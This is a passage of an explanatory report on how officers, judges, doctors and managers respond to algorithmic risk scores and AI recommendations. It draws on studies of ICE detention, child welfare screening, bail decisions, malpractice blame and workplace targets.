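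Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the June 2017 change. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The fall was sudden, so the new software is a much more likely cause than a gradual change in who was being arrested.

ICE's new software removed the recommendation and also changed how the tool scored flight risk, so officers may have been responding to both changes. Kentucky is the better test of a recommendation's own effect because the scoring method stayed the same there.

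Hausman's results are more useful for showing how the same officers treated different recommendations from the same tool. Before the change, they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. A general attitude to algorithms cannot explain this difference. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may help explain why they hardly ever released anyone against the tool's advice. Judges decide for themselves, while ICE officers answer to supervisors, who became more likely to overrule such releases after the change.

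The pattern seems to have continued. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people and ICE released only 3% of them, according to an audit reported by HSToday, a homeland security news site. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found that staff had not adequately justified 71% of them. An officer who expects that kind of review has a good reason to follow the tool. But the 97% acceptance rate does not only reflect officers' choices, because US law requires detention for some noncitizens.

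### Scores that a fault made wrong

Unlike ICE, which changed its tool on purpose, a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed its workers wrong scores by accident. Since August 2016, workers deciding which calls to investigate have seen a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the risk that the children will be removed from home or that someone will call about them again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", but workers can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

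For over a year, a fault caused the software to treat some information about families as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers took some notice of the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls, probably because the agency lacked the staff to do more, but they now investigated 71% of the calls whose correct scores warranted a mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool arrived.

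However, they overrode the mandatory label on about a third of the calls that displayed it, even though this required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of those calls overall, and 57% of the ones where the label was a mistake.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. These were good choices. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

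De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still consult the call and the county's records, which contained the information the tool had misread. The workers had also learned the job without a score, whereas Skitka's students were new to their task. It is uncertain whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well as their longer-serving colleagues.

If workers had ignored the displayed score completely, their decisions would also have matched the correct score more closely, since the call and the records both pointed to it. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests they did not ignore the tool. But among calls that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score did not affect decisions on these calls, it cannot have caused the rise on its own. Perhaps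 the tool encouraged workers to look more closely at the records, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

### How good the judges' overrides were

The hotline workers often had good reason to depart from the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether the same was true of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to the NBER's summary of the paper, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

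The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Angelova and colleagues could therefore evaluate every decision by one standard. But a judge who releases very few people will see little misconduct, however bad their judgment, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

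Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by relying on the way cases were assigned to judges, which was more or less random, so every judge saw similar defendants.

In an invented example, some judges release 80% of the low-scoring group, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 90% and see 13%, and the most lenient release 95% and see 13.5%. Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every ten points of extra release, so the estimated rate for the algorithm, which would release the whole group, is about 14%. If a judge who released 70% of all defendants saw misconduct in 16% of those released, the judge's overrides added 2 points. The researchers repeated this at different cut-offs to match each judge's release rate, and allowed for chance before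 counting how many judges did better than the algorithm.

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random.

An override log would not distinguish the better judges from the worse ones, because both groups overrode about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

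The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The worse judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put far more on demographic factors such as race.

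The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants, even though the algorithm had not necessarily recommended the earlier release.

These estimates depend on predicting how detained defendants would have behaved, but the results were similar with several prediction methods and definitions of misconduct. An override for another reason, such as concern that a defendant would lose their job in jail, would count as a mistake here because the law does not allow judges to consider such reasons.

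If these judges had faced the heavy penalty for wrong overrides in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, most of the overrides they still made should have been right. Either they had little to fear from overriding, or many were overconfident.

### Overriding a recommendation and still responding to it

Professionals in these settings may override one kind of recommendation much more often than the other. The table includes two other studies of judges that Hausman cites. In one of them, Stevenson and Doleac examined whether judges diverted offenders from prison. The Kentucky figure is the estimate calculated above.

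| Decision-makers | Lenient recommendations overridden | Strict recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |
| Judges in a study cited by Hausman | 12% | Over half |
| Judges in Stevenson and Doleac's study | 57% | 27% |
| Kentucky bail judges, after June 2011 | About 54% | No such recommendation |
| Allegheny hotline workers | No such recommendation | About 34% |

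If these decision-makers mainly feared blame for a bad release, they should all be more reluctant to override strict recommendations than lenient ones. The ICE officers and the judges in Stevenson and Doleac's study fit this prediction, but the judges in the second row do the opposite. Local expectations may matter more. For example, ICE wanted more detention, whereas the law directs the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues to release most defendants. Differences in how often people disagreed with the recommendations could also explain part of the pattern.

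A recommendation can influence judges who often override it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although defendants just above and below that score posed nearly the same risk. The same judges frequently overrode both recommendations. Kentucky's judges waived money bail for many more people once they had the legislature's advice, even though they rejected that advice in most cases.

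## Studies of blame, liability and institutional endorsement

Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results and McLaughlin and Spiess's model both assume that professionals take less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it. Weitzner's model predicts the opposite. Researchers have tested these ideas by describing a harmful decision to people and asking how they would judge the professional who made it.

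### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following AI, because the law favours standard treatment and an AI may recommend something unusual for a particular patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version.

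Each of 1,356 American adults read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the average rating was 5.77 for accepting the advice and 3.87 for rejecting it. The ratings were closer when the AI recommended the larger dose, with 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting.

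In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on independent medical experts. The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

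| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. When the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor therefore gets both kinds of protection by following it and neither by rejecting it. When the AI recommends an unusual dose, the doctor can have only one, and on these figures giving the standard dose protects slightly less than following the AI.

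The effect of the AI's agreement was much smaller among American adults in 2023, at 0.42 points, and the effect of standard care had fallen to 0.29 points. In all three newer groups, people judged doctors about equally whether they accepted or rejected unusual advice. People still rated doctors lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so changing attitudes to AI may not fully explain the decline.

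Tobia and colleagues expect the incentive to follow AI to grow as AI use becomes more common. The American figures have so far moved the other way, although two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so we cannot tell whether following the advice reduced blame or rejecting it increased blame.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues that included this comparison. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

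When the story did not mention AI, about 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly 75% did. The radiologist therefore lost far more support by disagreeing with a correct AI than they gained by agreeing with a mistaken one.

These results support McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption that a wrong override brings extra blame. They give weaker support to the idea that a recommendation shields people who follow it, which Albright's explanation needs. An AI system may also be a poor substitute for the Kentucky legislature, which had the authority to tell judges what it wanted. Weitzner's model is harder to test this way because it concerns a manager trying to judge a worker's skill, while a juror decides whether one decision was negligent.

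Knowing that the AI makes mistakes changed people's judgments. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, only a third of participants who were told how often the AI wrongly gave an all-clear sided with the patient. Bernstein believes that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that they sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it isn't. If so, publicity about an algorithm's errors could make overriding it safer, even for professionals who already knew about those errors.

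A radiologist can also reduce the blame by looking at the scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later experiment in which the AI again flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again missed it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75% of participants blamed the radiologist, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. The experiment had 282 participants, according to its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*.

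The 53% is close to the share who sided with the patient when there was no AI, though that share comes from a different experiment. Evidence of careful work may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with an AI. Working this carefully would also use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody yet knows whether a second look would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the problem too.

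### From a juror's verdict to a doctor's decision

The threshold model gives a rough estimate of how much this blame might change a radiologist's behaviour. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed bleed four times as bad as a false alarm, and so calls a scan clear only if the chance of a bleed is 20% or less. Suppose also that the radiologist weighs a missed bleed in proportion to the chance of losing a lawsuit over it. If the AI has flagged the scan, the chance of losing rises from 56% to about 75%, and the threshold drops to about 16%. If the AI has called the scan clear, the chance of losing falls to 50%, and the threshold rises to about 22%.

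These changes are modest. The radiologist would follow an AI's warning against their own judgment only when they estimate the chance of a bleed at between 16% and 20%. Blame on this scale would produce some extra compliance, but not the near-total acceptance of VioGén's ratings.

Overriding could be worse for doctors than the experiments suggest. Patients might be more likely to sue if the file contains a warning that the doctor rejected, and being sued is unpleasant and expensive even for doctors who win. The experiments also start with a patient who has already been harmed, so they don't measure how often harm occurs. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong may reduce the overall risk of a lawsuit by overriding it, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed.

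Actual jurors also hear from expert witnesses on both sides, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that the likely verdict still influences settlements. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of an invented legal decision, notes that people might assign responsibility differently if the outcome were good or mixed. A professional does not yet know the outcome when overriding a recommendation.

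Doctors respond to what they expect jurors to think, and those expectations may be wrong. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about liability both for relying on a flawed recommendation and for departing from the AI's advice. One psychiatrist expected to be at fault if they trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide. A doctor who expects blame either way has no clear reason to follow the AI. That could change if courts come to treat AI as part of normal care, since doctors might then face liability for ignoring it, according to commentators cited in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

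The juror studies also cover only some of the mistakes professionals can make. In the radiology cases, the AI gave a warning and the radiologist failed to act on it. A Spanish police officer who leaves a low rating in place is more like the radiologist who agrees with an AI's mistaken all-clear, and that radiologist gained little protection. This is another reason to doubt that officers accept low ratings because they fear blame.

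### Whose mistake looks like a departure from normal practice

The public's reaction to a mistake may depend on who usually makes the decision. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two online studies with 1,199 Americans. In the first, a college tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 applications, 30 of them from former students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm had to pick out those 30 and missed 16. In the second study, a person or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

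The researchers also varied which method was conventional. The conventional one had done the job for ten years, 85% of the industry used it, and the organisation depended on it. Participants then chose whether humans or algorithms should do the work in future. The table shows how many chose the kind of decision-maker that had just made the mistakes.

| Conventional method | Task | Chose humans after human errors | Chose algorithms after algorithmic errors |
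|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Admissions | 55% | 11% |
| Humans | Loudspeakers | 48% | 6% |
| Algorithms | Admissions | 18% | 19% |
| Algorithms | Loudspeakers | 7% | 31% |

People were far more forgiving of humans than of algorithms when humans were the convention, but when algorithms were the convention, this preference disappeared for admissions and reversed for loudspeakers.

People's opinions of the mistakes changed less than their choices. Participants rated how serious and worrying the admissions errors were on a six-point scale. They rated the algorithm's errors 0.78 points worse than the human's when humans were the convention, and 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. The gap narrowed mostly because participants judged the human's errors more harshly when algorithms were the convention (4.60, up from 4.23). Their ratings of the algorithm's errors barely changed (4.91, down from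 5.01).

Tariq and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some studies find algorithm aversion and others find appreciation. It could also help to reconcile algorithm aversion with compliance at work. In most laboratory experiments, human judgment is the familiar method and the algorithm is new, so people judge the algorithm's mistakes harshly. But in a police force where software has rated every case for years, overriding a rating is unusual. People may blame an officer whose override goes wrong for departing from normal practice, but blame nobody in particular when the rating is wrong.

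This extension is plausible but untested. Participants judged whole methods, not a person who had overruled one. They also had good reasons to prefer the conventional method, since replacing it could be disruptive and its wide use suggests that it works. A stronger test would describe an officer's mistaken override and vary only how long the police had used the software.

The Polish job centres are hard to explain by convention, because counsellors rarely changed a profile even in the early period, when the tool could hardly have become an established custom. The obligation to justify changes explains this better. Convention fits hospitals more easily, because the doctor's prescription is still the normal way to decide on a drug and the warning interrupts it. But anyone who already knows which workplaces have high acceptance rates can find a convention that fits them.

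### Telling people that they are responsible

If blame makes professionals follow algorithms, reminding them that they are responsible for a decision might make them comply more. Employers and regulators usually hope that responsibility will instead make people check the algorithm's advice.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 93 people in Austria, most of them psychology students. Participants played recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants but made three mistakes for each job, such as failing to recognise a university degree. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

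One group received basic instructions. Another also received a warning that systems like this make errors. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for checking the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. The table gives the results for the first job.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened | Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 |
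|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 |

The third group felt more responsible but did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices, perhaps because most people were already choosing more than four of the five suitable applicants. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

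In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission errors and fewer commission errors (following wrong advice) than participants who were not accountable.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they made a decision, but not when they were accountable for how it turned out. They also cite Skitka's group on how hard it is to make participants feel responsible in a laboratory, where they already expect to be evaluated. An instruction sheet may do little to strengthen that expectation.

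What people are accountable for probably matters more than whether they are accountable. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models a doctor who can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis, with 90% accuracy, or make an independent one, with 95% accuracy. Each error causes a loss of 2,000, so independent work prevents an average loss of 100 per patient (5% of 2,000). But it takes extra effort, which the doctor counts as a loss of 60. Independent work is therefore worth the effort only if the doctor bears more than 60% of the losses from errors. Below that share, the doctor confirms the AI's diagnosis.

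In this model, more liability reduces compliance because the doctor is liable for every error, including those made by following the AI. If the AI were more accurate than the doctor, the same liability would give the doctor another reason to follow it. A penalty only for wrong overrides encourages people to follow the recommendation however accurate it is. Skitka's participants were accountable for their overall accuracy, whereas Polish counsellors were accountable for changing a profile but not for accepting a bad one. Similarly, staff using the British IPIC tool must explain only their rejections.

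### When an employer sets a target

An employer can endorse an algorithm much more directly than by asking for explanations, by setting staff targets based on its predictions. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, manages care for older patients who need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Its software predicts how many days each patient will need to stay in a nursing home. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%, which is about five hours for a 20-day stay.

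UnitedHealth replied that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if that accurately describes the formal rules, staff with such a target would have a strong reason to stay close to the prediction. Their acceptance rate would reflect the strength of the target far more than their trust in the software.

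Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, observe that people who use algorithmic tools at work usually remain responsible for their decisions but have no say in whether their employer introduces the tool. They may have to follow a prediction to satisfy a manager and then defend the result to a patient's family.

### A law that judges could ignore

Official backing has much less effect when it does not reach the people making the decisions. A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool, and courts began using it in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and commission staff, about the tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

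After more than 100 mostly hostile public testimonies, the commission removed the tool's most controversial features before it reached judges. Judges saw no risk score. For defendants rated low or high risk, they saw only the words "Additional Information", which meant they should consider ordering a report on the defendant before sentencing.

Judges had practical reasons not to order a report. In some counties, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. In others, they already included a different risk assessment. A report could take 60 days, and a defendant facing a short sentence might have to wait in jail for it. Some judges did not know where to find the tool's recommendation.

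Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain this resistance. Most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and even enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed this tool. Many worried about racial bias or losing sight of the defendant's humanity, but these were secondary reasons for ignoring the tool.

The contrast with Kentucky suggests that a tool's legal backing matters less than what the law asks judges to do. Kentucky's law recommended a specific decision in each low- or moderate-risk case and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Pennsylvania's tool only suggested that a judge might want to read more. The two states also used their tools at different stages of a case and for different decisions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of having to give a reason.

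Interviews are good at uncovering reasons that an override log would miss, such as a judge not knowing that a recommendation existed, but less good at showing how common those reasons are. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more familiar with risk tools than their colleagues. People may also misremember or misunderstand why they made a decision. But the commission's own analysis of sentencing data found that the tool had made no difference, which supports what the judges said.

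### Using a recommendation only when it helps

Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. The judges had to get through many cases quickly, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. A high score could help them defend a decision that might otherwise look too harsh.

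A judge who wants to detain someone and then cites a high score has not really complied with the algorithm, but the case would be recorded as an acceptance. Selective use can therefore raise the acceptance rate for strict recommendations even if the algorithm changes no decisions. We cannot determine from the judges' accounts how often this happens.

Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the tool without usually agreeing with its scores. We would expect this from compliance bias, but a judge can think a score is wrong and still reach the recommended decision for other reasons. The survey also relied on judges' own descriptions of their behaviour.

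An experiment with managers provides firmer evidence that people use algorithms selectively. Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a fictional employee, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* An algorithm recommended either a high or a low rating for the employee's customer relationships, and managers could choose whether to use it. About 60% used the recommendation when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee.

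Blame can come from the person affected as well as from a court or supervisor. A manager who gives a low rating has to face the employee the next day, even if the company endorses the algorithm. This pressure is probably weaker for a Spanish police officer or a Polish counsellor, who may see a person only a few times.

Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one, whereas participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2016 experiments were more willing to use forecasts they could adjust. But when managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used the low rating. The employee would presumably have been just as unhappy, so fear of that reaction cannot fully explain why other managers refused to use it. The researchers found that managers who could change the weights felt they understood the algorithm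 better. They may also have found the rating easier to defend.
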